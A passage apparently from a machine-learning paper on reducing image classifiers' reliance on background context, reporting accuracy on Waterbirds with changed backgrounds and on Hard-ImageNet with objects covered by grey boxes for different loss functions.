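Accuracy on changed backgrounds doesn't depend on the map or on where the network stores its information. If background clues had only moved into the bird's cells, the network would still mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. The rise in this accuracy from 41.7 to 73.3 per cent therefore shows that the network relies less on the habitat. Accuracy is still higher in the usual habitats, at 94.4 per cent, which shows that the network still uses the habitat to some extent, even with a context ratio of only 12.9 per cent.

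Covering the object with a grey box is another test that needs no heatmap. On Hard-ImageNet, the energy-based loss reduced accuracy on the covered images from 79.4 to 73.2 per cent. CR-CE reduced it to 45.8 per cent, but also lowered accuracy by 4.4 points when the object was visible. With 14 by 14 maps, CR-CE reduced accuracy on the covered images to 32.4 per cent, still well above chance, and the drop with the object visible grew to 7.3 points.
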